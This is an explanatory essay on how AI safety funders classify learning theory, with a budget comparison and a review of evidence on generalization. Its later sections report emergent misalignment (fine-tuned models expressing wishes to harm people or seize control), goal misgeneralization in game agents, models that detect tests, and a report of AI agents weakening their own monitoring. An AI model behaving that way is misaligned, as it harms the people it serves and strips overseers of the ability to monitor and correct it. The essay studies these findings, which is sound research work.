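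Some of those funders would benefit commercially from research that makes training cheaper. OpenAI's contribution is about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division also belong to the coalition. There is no sign that they steered the selection toward such research, but they would have had little reason to insist on a rule against funding it.

AISI's grant terms suit theorists who run series of experiments better than those who work on long proofs. It recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if it paid for them directly, compared with three years under MFAI and five under MoDL. It normally pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones. This is awkward for a mathematician who may spend a year on a proof and then find that the statement is false, although AISI does accept a research paper as the final product.

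### The theorists among the 60

At least two of the 60 projects are clearly learning theory. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes one by Yonatan Kahn, a professor at the University of Toronto. Theorists usually test their ideas on very simple artificial data, because nobody knows the true structure of real text or photographs. Kahn wants to use simulated data from high-energy physics, which are complicated but generated from known parameters, so researchers can check whether a network has learned those parameters. He hopes to use these data to predict and test how networks learn, generalize and scale.

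The Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program, run by the research organization CIFAR, pays $165,000 (presumably in Canadian dollars) for one year of Kahn's project, with a possible second year. Canada therefore funds research on scaling laws as safety research, without requiring that the work be tied to a particular system.

The other clear case is Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli's project at Stanford on an optimizer called Energy Conserving Descent. Developers can't easily predict which solution today's optimizers will reach, but this one's behavior should follow a known probability distribution. If the method works, Silverstein and Ganguli could calculate in advance which solutions are likely, and perhaps adjust the training to favor what UK AISI calls "more complex, aligned solutions rather than simpler, misaligned ones". In the cow example, they would make the shape-only solution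 more probable before training starts.

They will also test whether a change to the transformer, the architecture behind most chatbots, makes training converge faster and improves performance. So a safety fund is openly paying for an experiment on capabilities. That may be reasonable, since developers are unlikely to adopt a safer optimizer if it's slower than the one they have. But the experiment could also speed up training without improving alignment, and then the fund would have paid only for a faster optimizer. Ganguli also leads the Simons Foundation's collaboration on the physics of learning, where nobody calls the research safety research, so in his case at least, the label depends on the funder.

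Ben Van Roy, also at Stanford, has a project close to learning theory. He will build a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned AI system that poses catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. Whether this is learning theory depends on how closely the model resembles real neural networks. Two other projects use statistics to study training. Linglong Kong at the University of Alberta asks whether corrective training can reliably remove bad behavior that appears after a model's release, and a team led by John Duchi asks what data an AI system needs to reflect people's honest preferences.

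Many of the grants have nothing to do with learning theory. A team at the ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen studies whether models can tell that they are being tested. TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026) reports that the economists Alex Smolin and Piotr Dworczak are designing ways for people and AI systems to interact when their aims differ. Two other economists, Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, lead a project on incentives. Of 11 projects that the funders or the winners' institutions have described, two are learning theory and three more arguably are. These 11 aren't a random sample, so the share among all 60 could easily be half or twice as large.

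A funded project's stated purpose is even weaker evidence at AISI than at NSF. After the first stage, AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant an adviser, and its team helped applicants sharpen their "theory of change", their account of how the research would lead to safer AI. Theorists who had never thought about alignment would have received expert help explaining why their work matters for it. This help might improve the research, especially if it changes the question they try to answer. But a convincing paragraph about safety also partly reflects the quality of the advice.

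UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the call that was most open to learning theory, has run only once so far. In February the government said that a second round would open in the summer. By August the project had closed to applications, and the institute said, without giving a reason, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants.

### Private funders ask about the same problem

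Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, belongs to the Alignment Project's coalition and also has its own safety program. Its priorities for this year, set out in *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), include the question, familiar to learning theorists, of why training settles on one solution when many others would fit the data. Schmidt Sciences also wants to know which theoretical predictions about inductive bias hold in practice, and where they fail. A theorist with a new prediction would probably have to test it on realistic models.

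Schmidt Sciences is also interested in what it calls "safety scaling laws", which would predict how autonomy and other properties that bear on risk grow with a model's size and computing power. AISI has one similar question, about whether scaling laws could forecast when signs of hidden goals will appear, in addition to its general question about exponents. Research that predicts risk instead of loss can still advance capabilities, because autonomy is itself a capability that companies want. But a law that only forecasts autonomy is less useful to a company than a method for changing the exponent.

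Schmidt Sciences excludes near-term product engineering, policy research, and tests of general capabilities that have no clear link to safety. It also sends projects purely about interpretability to a separate programme. Its list of exclusions does not include learning theory or research that might speed up capabilities.

Private money has also funded learning theory under a safety label for some time. In January 2025, Good Ventures' *Timaeus* (2025) recorded two grants totaling $1,557,000 to Timaeus, a research group that uses singular learning theory to study how data and architecture determine generalization. The grants were listed under the same heading as the $5 million for NSF's program, "potential risks from advanced AI." *Position* (2026) argues that a science of AI must study training dynamics, and one of its authors has a technical AI safety grant from Coefficient Giving. The same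 philanthropy has therefore paid for both safety research under NSF's strict conditions and learning theory that isn't tied to a concrete system.

### AI Forge

The newest American program is AI Forge, which NSF runs with the military research agency DARPA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agencies asked universities to describe their expertise by June 22, 2026, and planned to start a forum of universities, companies and government bodies that summer to fund and manage projects. NSF lists three areas: interpretability, control (keeping AI systems within bounds and correctable) and robustness against deliberate attack. These areas are divided into 15 research challenges, which the agencies will revise every six months.

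DARPA's *AI Forge* has no separate area for learning theory. The closest match is part of one challenge in the control area, "goal misgeneralization", in which something a model learned works during training but fails catastrophically in a new situation. An image classifier that fails to identify a cow on a beach is a mild example. DARPA suggests practical remedies, such as better fine-tuning and models that detect their own uncertainty and request help. Under interpretability, DARPA is also interested in tracing strange behavior back to a particular part of training. A theorist could contribute to either topic, but the agencies want fast projects with results that the military and intelligence services can use, and it would be hard to persuade them to fund a general account of inductive bias.

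The agencies do not try to separate safety from capabilities. Erwin Gianchandani, who heads NSF's technology directorate, said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. NSF's budget is shifting toward that directorate, which moves money to a safety program with little room for learning theory and away from the directorates that have traditionally paid for such theory.

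### How much the label changes the total

The table below gives each program's planned budget per year, calculated by dividing the total by the length of the program's longest grants. The table counts MFAI as three overlapping rounds of $8.5 million each. The Alignment Project's budget is converted to dollars at the rate in Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, which gave £15 million as $20 million.

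| Program | Current label | Planned total | Longest grants | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoDL (NSF and Simons) | Theory | $20 million | 5 years | $4.0 million |
| MFAI (NSF) | Theory | $25.5 million | 3 years | $8.5 million |
| Physics of Learning (Simons) | Theory | $8 million | 4 years | $2.0 million |
| **All theory programs** | | | | **$14.5 million** |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF and Open Philanthropy) | Safety | $20 million | 4 years | $5.0 million |
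| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | Safety | $36 million | 2 years | $18.0 million |
| **All safety programs** | | | | **$23.0 million** |
| **Safety total if theory programs count as safety** | | | | **$37.5 million** |

Counting the theory programs as safety research would raise the safety total by 63 percent, from $23 million to $37.5 million a year. A stricter definition would instead exclude the learning theory that the Alignment Project already funds. If two elevenths of the Alignment Project's money goes to theory, as the projects described above suggest, the total would fall to about $20 million. Classifying the same research differently can therefore almost double the total.

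The effect is much larger for NSF alone. Its safety programme is $5 million a year, including Open Philanthropy's share. MFAI and NSF's half of MoDL add $10.5 million, so NSF could report about three times as much safety research by changing one definition. Comparisons between agencies' safety budgets therefore depend on whether each agency counts theory as safety research.

These amounts are rough because the programs didn't all run in the same years, and the MoDL grants were due to end around 2025. The table also leaves out NSF's standing programs, the ERC, AI Forge and other private safety grants. Neither NSF's standing programs nor the ERC reports spending on learning theory separately. A single ERC Starting Grant for theory, at €1.5 million over five years, would add about €300,000 a year. Public funders probably support dozens of theorists through grants like this, so the label's effect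 in dollars is likely larger than the table suggests.

Safety is a small part of AI research by any of these counts. In fiscal 2024, NSF planned to spend $10 million on its safety program, 1.6 percent of the roughly $636 million it spent on AI. Adding one round of MFAI would bring the share to 2.9 percent. Both percentages are probably too low, because some of NSF's other AI grants must also bear on safety.

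Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams make up less than 5 percent of all staff at one large AI developer, less than 3 percent at two others, less than 2 percent at a fourth and less than 1 percent at a fifth. These figures count all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of the research staff is probably higher. They also depend on what counts as a safety team. *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of an online survey of safety research, counts the study of how structure forms during training as safety work and estimates that 10 to 50 people do it full-time. If a company moved its own researchers on training dynamics into a safety team, its share would rise even if their work stayed the same.

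## Does alignment depend on understanding generalization?

People who count learning theory as safety research usually argue that developers can't reliably align a model without understanding how it generalizes. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers align models mainly by choosing training data, such as sample answers and human ratings of answers.
2. Many different solutions fit those data, and they behave differently in new situations.
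3. The inductive bias of the training method picks one of these solutions.
4. Developers can't test a model in every situation it will face later.
5. Developers can therefore be confident in a model only if they have a theory of which solution training picks.

The first step is true of most current methods. Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk, points out that they are ordinary training methods with different data. When developers reward a model for correct answers to math problems, it gets better at reasoning. When they reward it for answers that people prefer, it becomes a more helpful and polite assistant. (Hoogland is at Timaeus, the research group that Good Ventures funds.)

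The cow classifier illustrated the second and third steps with two parameters, and larger networks have far more freedom. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, cites a proof that a two-layer network with $2n + d$ parameters can fit any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ measurements each. For 1,000 examples with 10 measurements each, 2,010 parameters are enough to fit even random labels. The fourth step is also hard to dispute, because the usual test on fresh examples from the same source can't distinguish between two solutions that agree on everything from that source.

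The argument is weak at its fifth step. The first four steps imply only that good results in training and testing aren't enough to justify confidence in a model. A theory of training could provide that confidence, but so might closely examining the finished model's internals or strictly limiting what it can do.

### How much its supporters claim

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make stronger and weaker versions of the claim in one paper. Their title says alignment requires understanding how data shape generalization, and their introduction calls that understanding necessary. Later they make the claim conditional, saying that anyone who wants to solve alignment *by shaping the data* needs this understanding. In the conclusion, they write that progress on aligning superintelligent systems "may ultimately depend" on it. The conditional version is much easier to defend than the title because it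 leaves open that developers could align models by other means.

Hoogland, who co-wrote the paper, was more tentative in the talk, saying that engineers needed theory at some point to make steam engines safe and that "maybe the same is true for AI systems."

Learning theorist Mikhail Belkin makes a claim that extends well beyond alignment. Imbue's *Can we develop theoretical explanations for today's AI systems?* (2023) quotes him as calling a mathematical theory of deep learning "a prerequisite for managing risk" as society adopts AI. By a theory, he means finding quantities that researchers can measure and describing their patterns mathematically, as physicists and engineers do. He doesn't insist on rigorous proofs. Scaling laws meet this standard, so Belkin's prerequisite is already partly in place.

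*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) turns the argument into a mathematical question. Classical learning theory gives the number of examples a learner needs to do well on more examples of the same kind. The paper instead studies how many *requirements* a learner needs to see. Each requirement has its own examples, its own loss and a maximum acceptable loss. The maker of a driverless tractor might train it to brake for cows on grass and cows in snow, and hope that it also brakes for cows on a beach. The maker can use the framework to determine when this hope is justified, but only under assumptions about how the requirements in training relate to the others. Somebody still has to write down requirements that capture what the maker wants. So even a finished theory of this kind would give only conditional assurance.

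### When a simpler solution beats a better one

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues rest their central worry on a formula from singular learning theory. Suppose a learner doesn't take downhill steps but gives every possible setting of the parameters a probability, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as examples come in. Now divide the settings into regions, each around one solution. The probability of a region is proportional to $e^{-F}$, where $F$ is called its free energy, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory, showed that with many examples

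$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $L$ is the average loss per example of the best solution in the region, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, is the measure of complexity in AISI's questions for learning theorists.

Formally, $\lambda$ is defined so that the volume of settings whose loss is within a small amount $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. In the cow classifier, these settings form a strip along the line $a + 3b = 1$ with width proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If a single point had the lowest loss, they would form a small ellipse with area proportional to $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ would be 1. A network with $d$ parameters and one isolated best point has $\lambda = d/2$. Real networks have lower values because many of their parameters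 can change without affecting the output. Hoogland gives the example of a neuron that never activates, where the weights applied to its output can take any value.

In the formula, the penalty for loss is proportional to $n$, while the penalty for complexity grows only with its logarithm. With few examples, a simple solution can therefore be more probable than a more accurate one.

Suppose the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.001 and its $\lambda$ is lower by 5. The simple solution remains favored as long as $0.001\,n < 5 \log n$, which is true until $n$ reaches about 54,500.

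| Training examples | Simple solution's extra penalty for loss | Accurate solution's extra penalty for complexity | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 46.1 | Simple, by over a trillion to 1 |
| 50,000 | 50.0 | 54.1 | Simple, by about 60 to 1 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | Neither |
| 60,000 | 60.0 | 55.0 | Accurate, by about 150 to 1 |
| 100,000 | 100.0 | 57.6 | Accurate, by over a trillion to 1 |

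The switch is abrupt. A developer who tested the learner at 50,000 examples and again at 60,000 would probably find two quite different solutions, even though the data came from the same source and the loss had barely changed.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider a case in which the simple solution is misaligned and the more accurate one is what the developers wanted. Human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so they expect a rule of thumb that is right most of the time to be simpler than the values themselves. Training could then produce the rule of thumb even if the data specified the intended behavior perfectly, because there weren't enough examples.

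More encouragingly, the formula also implies that a developer who knows which situations to include can bring about the switch with far less data. A loss gap of 0.001 might mean that the simple solution is slightly worse everywhere, or that its loss is one full unit higher on one example in 1,000. In the second case, the training data contain about 55 of these distinguishing examples when the switch happens. If only one example in a million is distinguishing, the switch happens at about 92 million examples, of which about 92 are distinguishing. If the developer raises their share to one in 50, about 1,900 examples in total are enough.

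The problem is worse when both solutions fit the data equally well. Their losses then cancel, and the simple solution's advantage of $5 \log n$ keeps growing, so more data from the same source only make the Bayesian learner more certain of the simple solution.

### Does the formula apply to real training?

The formula leaves out smaller terms. In the example, each unit of difference in those terms would move the switch by about 1,100 examples, so 54,500 is less precise than it looks. The formula also assumes many independent examples from one source. In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions affect which examples it sees next, though *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) proves that a similar trade-off holds there.

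A bigger problem is that developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the parameters, rather than by Bayes' rule. The cow classifier shows how the two methods can give different results. All the solutions on its line have the same loss and the same $\lambda$, so the formula gives no reason to expect the classifier to use background rather than shape. The Bayesian result then depends on the probabilities the learner assigned before training. If these follow a bell curve centered on zero, the most probable solution is $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$, which is where gradient descent ended up when it started from zero. But gradient descent stays at the shape-only solution if it starts there, whereas the Bayesian result doesn't depend on a starting point.

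There is some evidence that real training resembles the Bayesian picture anyway. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and others on small transformers that learned to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated $\lambda$, then moved to a memorizing solution with a higher one. The number of training steps seemed to play the role that $n$ plays in the formula. The simpler solution generalized better here, so simplicity and misalignment don't always go together.

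Other researchers have since built tools on the theory, such as the method in *Patterning* (2026) for choosing data that favor one solution. Researchers don't yet know how closely gradient descent follows the formula in general.

Even a complete explanation of why models generalize would not be enough to show that they are safe. As Levine notes, nothing in the theory guarantees that a model learns the intended solution rather than a shortcut. The theory also describes how well a model does on new data from the same source as its training data, whereas safety depends heavily on what it does with data from other sources.

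### The agent that ran past the coin

The classic evidence that training can produce the wrong solution comes from video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles skillfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

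Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. They found it in other games too, and it appeared consistently when they repeated the training with different random starts. In one maze, the agent learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese had always been. In another game, the agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent routinely gathered all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed its rewards.

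Another maze experiment shows inductive bias especially clearly. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random, and the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The training data gave no reason to favor color over shape or the reverse. Nobody had intended either preference or had a theory that predicted which one the agent would learn. It chose the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials.

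The fix for CoinRun didn't require theory. When just 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin much more often. But a fix won't always be this easy. In the cheese maze, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a larger and larger area around the corner, and the agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large. In both games, the researchers also knew which two goals they had to separate, because they had designed the confusion themselves.

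Theorists have made some progress since then. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the usual aim of training, a high average reward, with the aim of minimizing the worst regret, where regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent got. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level in 1,000. An agent that always runs right and misses the coin in those levels still averages 9.99 points out of 10, so training for average reward does little to correct it. But its regret in those levels is the full 10 points, so training to minimize the worst regret would have to correct it. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it minimizes the worst regret. In small grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always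 find a policy that minimized the worst regret. These methods still need some levels in which the intended goal and the mistaken one lead to different behavior.

A general theory is much further away. Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks how likely a trained two-layer network is to follow the coin or simply go right, if a given share of the training levels have randomly placed coins. Mathematicians know the answer for linear policies. It depends on how the designer encodes the game as numbers, not on the random starting weights. (The starting weights did matter for the cow classifier, which used a different loss.) For real networks, the question is open even with two neurons in the hidden layer. So theory can't yet predict what such networks will do in a drastically simplified version of the game, though experimenters fixed the behavior in the original by changing 2 percent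 of the data.

Understanding generalization is also different from improving it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with an internal model of the world. A more accurate model would normally help the agent in new situations, but if the agent has the wrong goal, the improvement helps it reach that goal. A theorist who finds out how to make skills generalize hasn't necessarily improved alignment, and may have made misaligned agents more dangerous.

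### Bad code, bad advice

The coin agents were small and played simple games. The most discussed evidence from large language models is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They took GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on a narrow set of examples of insecure code. Its answers to questions unrelated to code then included wishes to harm people or take over the world. A version fine-tuned on secure code did not give such answers.

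Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions Betley's team had selected because the answers were interesting, but 6 percent on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Six percent is still high for a model whose new training data contained only code.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of either insecure or secure code, then had it complete 240 sentences, three times each. Another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure-code version of one model finished it with "end the friendship", while the insecure-code version described confronting the person with a gun.

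GPT-4o became misaligned again, but only two of the 12 open models did so in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. Developers who first try out a training method on small, cheap models may therefore miss the misalignment.

The researchers also saved copies of the models during training and found that the models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 percent of the task performance. In the other two, stopping early kept only 75 and 87 percent. "Avoided" means that the difference from the secure-code model was no longer statistically significant, so a small effect may have remained. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies, a much lower learning rate removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

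This is a useful fix, and Schreiber and Goldstein found it by trial. A developer who wants to use it must measure misalignment during training, and so must already know to look for it. Betley's team discovered the effect only because they asked a coding model about topics other than code.

Other results suggest that the effect is real but inconsistent. Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced it with reinforcement learning on models that reason step by step. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule in one such fine-tuning but found no convincing solution that fit the data as well without the broad misalignment. Early stopping could still prevent much of the misalignment if the last small reduction in loss causes most of it.

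*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples realigned a misaligned model almost immediately. But the good and bad examples differed in length. When the lengths were matched, most of this rapid realignment disappeared, and the models could be made misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. A developer who had trusted the first result would have misunderstood how to repair a model.

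Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sorts the explanations into three groups. Some researchers think fine-tuning strengthens a villainous "persona" already latent in the model. Others think the model picks up the intent implied by the data, since someone who hands over insecure code without a warning is probably malicious. A third group attributes the effects to the training process itself. It includes Soligo and colleagues, whose paper "Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard" is listed in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026).

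Soligo's idea is the closest to the five-step argument. A model can fit the insecure code by learning either to write bad code or to be bad in general. If training reaches the general solution more easily, inductive bias explains the result. The same bias might help developers, because training a model to behave well in a few areas could make it behave well in many. With a good theory, developers could predict when to expect the harmful effect and when to expect the helpful one, which they currently have to find out by experiment.

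### Could developers manage without a theory?

Engineers built working steam engines long before anyone understood thermodynamics. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers came to need the theory for safety, because people died in accidents as engines ran at higher pressures and temperatures. The history gives this argument less support, because early safety measures didn't depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland describes a boiler explosion on a steamboat at Norwich in 1817 that killed ten people and led Parliament to set up a committee on steam engine safety. The committee recommended safety valves, pressure tests, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. It also wanted long-term research, but thermodynamics came decades later.

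Nuclear power is a better example for the theorists. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that nobody could run a modern reactor safely without nuclear physics. But reactors came out of that physics, so they can't show what happens when engineers build first and look for a theory later. Aircraft are closer to AI in this respect. Simon and colleagues describe how inventors developed airplanes by trial and error, and how the aerodynamic theory that followed led to better ones. Zittrain, a law and technology scholar, points out that people also used aspirin for most of a century before scientists could explain how it worked. He calls such unexplained solutions "intellectual debt" and warns that the debt is growing quickly in machine learning.

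The best reply to the steam-engine objection is that nobody knows of a test for language models comparable to a boiler's pressure test. A boiler that holds at twice its working pressure will almost certainly hold at its working pressure, so one harsh test covers many milder situations. A language model that refuses a thousand dangerous requests may still agree to the next one because of how it is worded. Unlike a boiler, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

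A second objection is that developers already align models fairly well by trial and error. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues agree that fine-tuning and human feedback are surprisingly effective, but argue that the results are shallow, since a little further training can undo them, as in emergent misalignment. They add that what developers have learned from today's models may not carry over to much more capable ones. Neither point shows that a theory would make alignment more durable, and developers might achieve that with better data and much more testing.

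Monitoring and outside limits may not need a theory of generalization. A driverless tractor with a bumper that cuts the engine on contact will stop for a cow whether its classifier relies on shape or background. Such limits become harder to design as systems gain more ways around them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two of its AI agents had weakened the systems that monitored them, and said it had no "satisfying explanation" yet (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). If the monitor is itself a trained model, its developers also have to ask how it generalizes.

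Outside limits can make a system less dangerous without aligning it, as the bumper does for a misaligned tractor. So this objection doesn't refute the claim that *alignment* requires theory, but it does weaken the claim that *safety* does, which is the claim that matters for a safety budget. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues admit that the understanding they want may be unattainable. If it is, developers will have to rely on limits despite their drawbacks.

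The last objection is that the theory researchers are now building may be the wrong kind. Simon and colleagues say it favors accurate predictions of average behavior over worst-case guarantees and mostly describes broad statistics. Safety engineers care about rare events. Dietterich (2025), a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, puts the acceptable risk of death in freeway driving at one per 100 million hours. A theory could predict a model's average error to six decimal places and still miss a failure that rare. The guarantees of classical learning theory don't help much either, because they cover only inputs from the same distribution as the training data, as Dietterich notes.

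Testing has the same difficulty. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one death in 100 million hours, a manufacturer would need about 300 million hours of driving without a death. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles driving nonstop would take 34 years. A theory that explains why a model fails could do better than either, by identifying dangerous situations that testers could then create on purpose. The free-energy formula is some evidence for this, since it roughly estimates how many rare examples a Bayesian learner needs, and the regret method targets the worst levels directly. But both require someone to have supplied the rare case.

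### Necessary for which systems?

Some alignment seems possible without theory. A small change to the data largely fixed the coin agents, and early stopping prevented most of the emergent misalignment. Theory could still help, for example if somebody solved Levine's version of the coin game, because designers could then calculate before training how many unusual levels to include. But safety funders can't count on that benefit until theorists succeed with networks far larger than two neurons.

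The third possibility is that theory becomes necessary above some level of capability. Trial and error works only if developers notice a failure and can recover from it. They could do both with a game character that ran past a coin. But they may not notice the failures of a system that behaves well whenever it detects a test, and they may be unable to recover if a system's first serious failure does permanent damage. Noticing failures is already harder because some models can detect tests. The finding that only the largest open models became consistently misaligned also suggests that experience with weaker systems can mislead developers. This is the most plausible version of the prerequisite argument, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues mostly argue for it when they discuss superintelligent systems.

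Nobody knows where that level is, and reaching it wouldn't make learning theory the only option. Interpretability might reveal which solution a trained model has learned, even if nobody can explain why training produced it. Governments could also ban systems that nobody knows how to check.

By Hoogland's account, scientific understanding of steam engines came 20 to 50 years after the parliamentary committee asked for research. If a theory of deep learning does turn out to be necessary, funders who waited for proof that they needed it might then have to wait about as long for the theory.

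## What has learning theory contributed to safety so far?

Learning theory's tested contribution to safety is small. Learning theorists have developed measurements that work in small models, and they have explained several failures after experimenters found them. Developers use some findings about how networks store and memorize data, but those findings came mostly from experiments and very simple models.

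### Guarantees that failed

For decades, theorists tried to guarantee generalization by proving limits on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data from the same source. These limits, called generalization bounds, typically shrink as the number of training examples grows and increase with the complexity of the functions the model could represent. In *The paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, recounts how the standard bounds failed to explain the success of large networks. Taken at face value, they implied that a network with even 100,000 parameters should be useless on new data. By the mid-2010s, networks with tens of millions of parameters were solving image problems that no other method had solved.

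Theorists hoped to rescue the bounds by showing that standard training produces only simple networks. In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained ordinary image classifiers on photographs with random labels, so no pattern linked the photographs to their labels. The networks memorized the labels with little extra training. One network reproduced the random labels for 95.2 percent of its training images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

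Suppose a network that sorts pictures into ten categories is trained on random labels and memorizes them. It gets everything right in training but only about 10 percent right on new pictures, a gap of 90 percentage points. Any bound on this gap that depends only on the network, the training method and the number of examples has to allow for a gap that large. The same bound applies when the labels are correct, so it can't guarantee a gap below 90 points there either, even though the real gap is much smaller.

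A commenter on Chan's post reasonably objected that theorists already had bounds that avoid this problem because they depend on the solution that training finds. But Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) found in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that many of the bounds developed for deep networks can get worse as the training set grows, when they should explain why more data improves generalization.

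Some newer bounds use the length of a compressed description of what the model has learned. Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, a survey of theory about language models, give one for models that learn several related tasks together:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ell \log 2 + \log(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the description in bits, $N$ is the number of examples and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose there are 100 million examples and $\delta$ is 5 percent. A billion uncompressed 16-bit parameters give a gap of up to 745 percentage points, which rules out nothing. If someone can compress the solution to a million bits, the limit falls to about 6 points. That is a real guarantee, but like the older ones it wouldn't help with the cow on the beach. Gan and colleagues list the mathematical limits of safety guarantees among the open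 problems.

### Predictions instead of guarantees

Much of the field has since moved from worst-case guarantees to predictions of typical behavior. Simon and colleagues made the case for this approach in April 2026, with five lines of evidence that a scientific theory is emerging:

1. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, including deep linear networks.
2. Networks become easier to analyze as their width or depth approaches infinity, and some of the results carry over to real ones.
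3. Simple formulas, such as scaling laws, describe the overall behavior of very complicated systems.
4. Theorists can separate the effects of training settings, such as the step size, from the rest of the training process.
5. Different networks often learn similar internal representations.

The second line of research has produced a result about inductive bias. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment in which a network with 200 neurons learned to imitate a much smaller one. When they multiplied the network's output by 30, its weights hardly moved during training, although the loss fell. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with the features of the smaller network. So the scale factor alone determined whether the network learned the relevant features or relied on the random ones it started with. According to the prerequisite argument, safety research needs this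 kind of knowledge, but a 200-neuron network is far smaller than the ones used in chatbots.

They give three reasons for wanting a theory: to understand intelligence, to build better AI systems and to make AI safer. In the four sentences on safety, they argue that regulators will struggle with a technology that nobody can clearly describe, and that a theory could supply the description. They mention only one specific way theory might improve safety, which is indirectly, by supporting mechanistic interpretability. For building better systems, however, they can already cite results, such as scaling laws that help companies decide how to spend their computing budgets.

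Chan isn't convinced that the theory will be useful. In *Quick Paper Review*, Chan argues that this kind of theory has mostly explained facts that experimenters already knew. The notable exception is a set of rules for choosing training settings for larger models, but Chan thinks engineers could have found these rules by experiment or with simple toy models. In the comments, Chan adds that toy models of "superposition" have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory.

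In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across many neurons, with some overlap between the patterns. Interpretability researchers used this idea to develop sparse autoencoders, which separate the overlapping features. Chan reports that at least one leading AI company uses variants of them in production.

This example is weaker evidence against learning theory than it seems, because a simple model that explains what networks represent counts as learning theory as defined here, even if its mathematics is easy. But the best-known toy models came from Anthropic in 2022, so they don't show that public grants for theorems would have produced the same result.

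One commenter drew a different lesson from the weak record, which is that the field lacks a theory of data. In this view, theorists already have a fairly impressive account of the learning process, and its failure to explain the largest language models suggests that the important complexity lies in the data. Chan replied that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalization must take into account what the network is learning. Chan also asked why a theory of data would be useful when the theory of learning hasn't been. And a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, so generalization has to depend partly on the learner.

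Simon and colleagues regard the two kinds of theory as complementary, which seems right because the error in the cow example came from the data and the training method together. Some pieces of a theory of data exist. Gan and colleagues describe "data mixing laws", which researchers fit to small models and then use to predict a large model's loss after training on a new mixture of sources such as web pages, books and code. But these laws describe a dataset only by the proportion from each source, so they can't predict which of two rules a network will learn from it.

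Chan is no opponent of theory. In the comments on *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, Chan calls for much more investment in theory research and reports having become slightly more positive after reading further about very wide networks. Chan also credits singular learning theory with a real insight that older theory lacked, about the many ways in which a network's weights can change without affecting its loss. (Another theorist replied that the insight is much older.)

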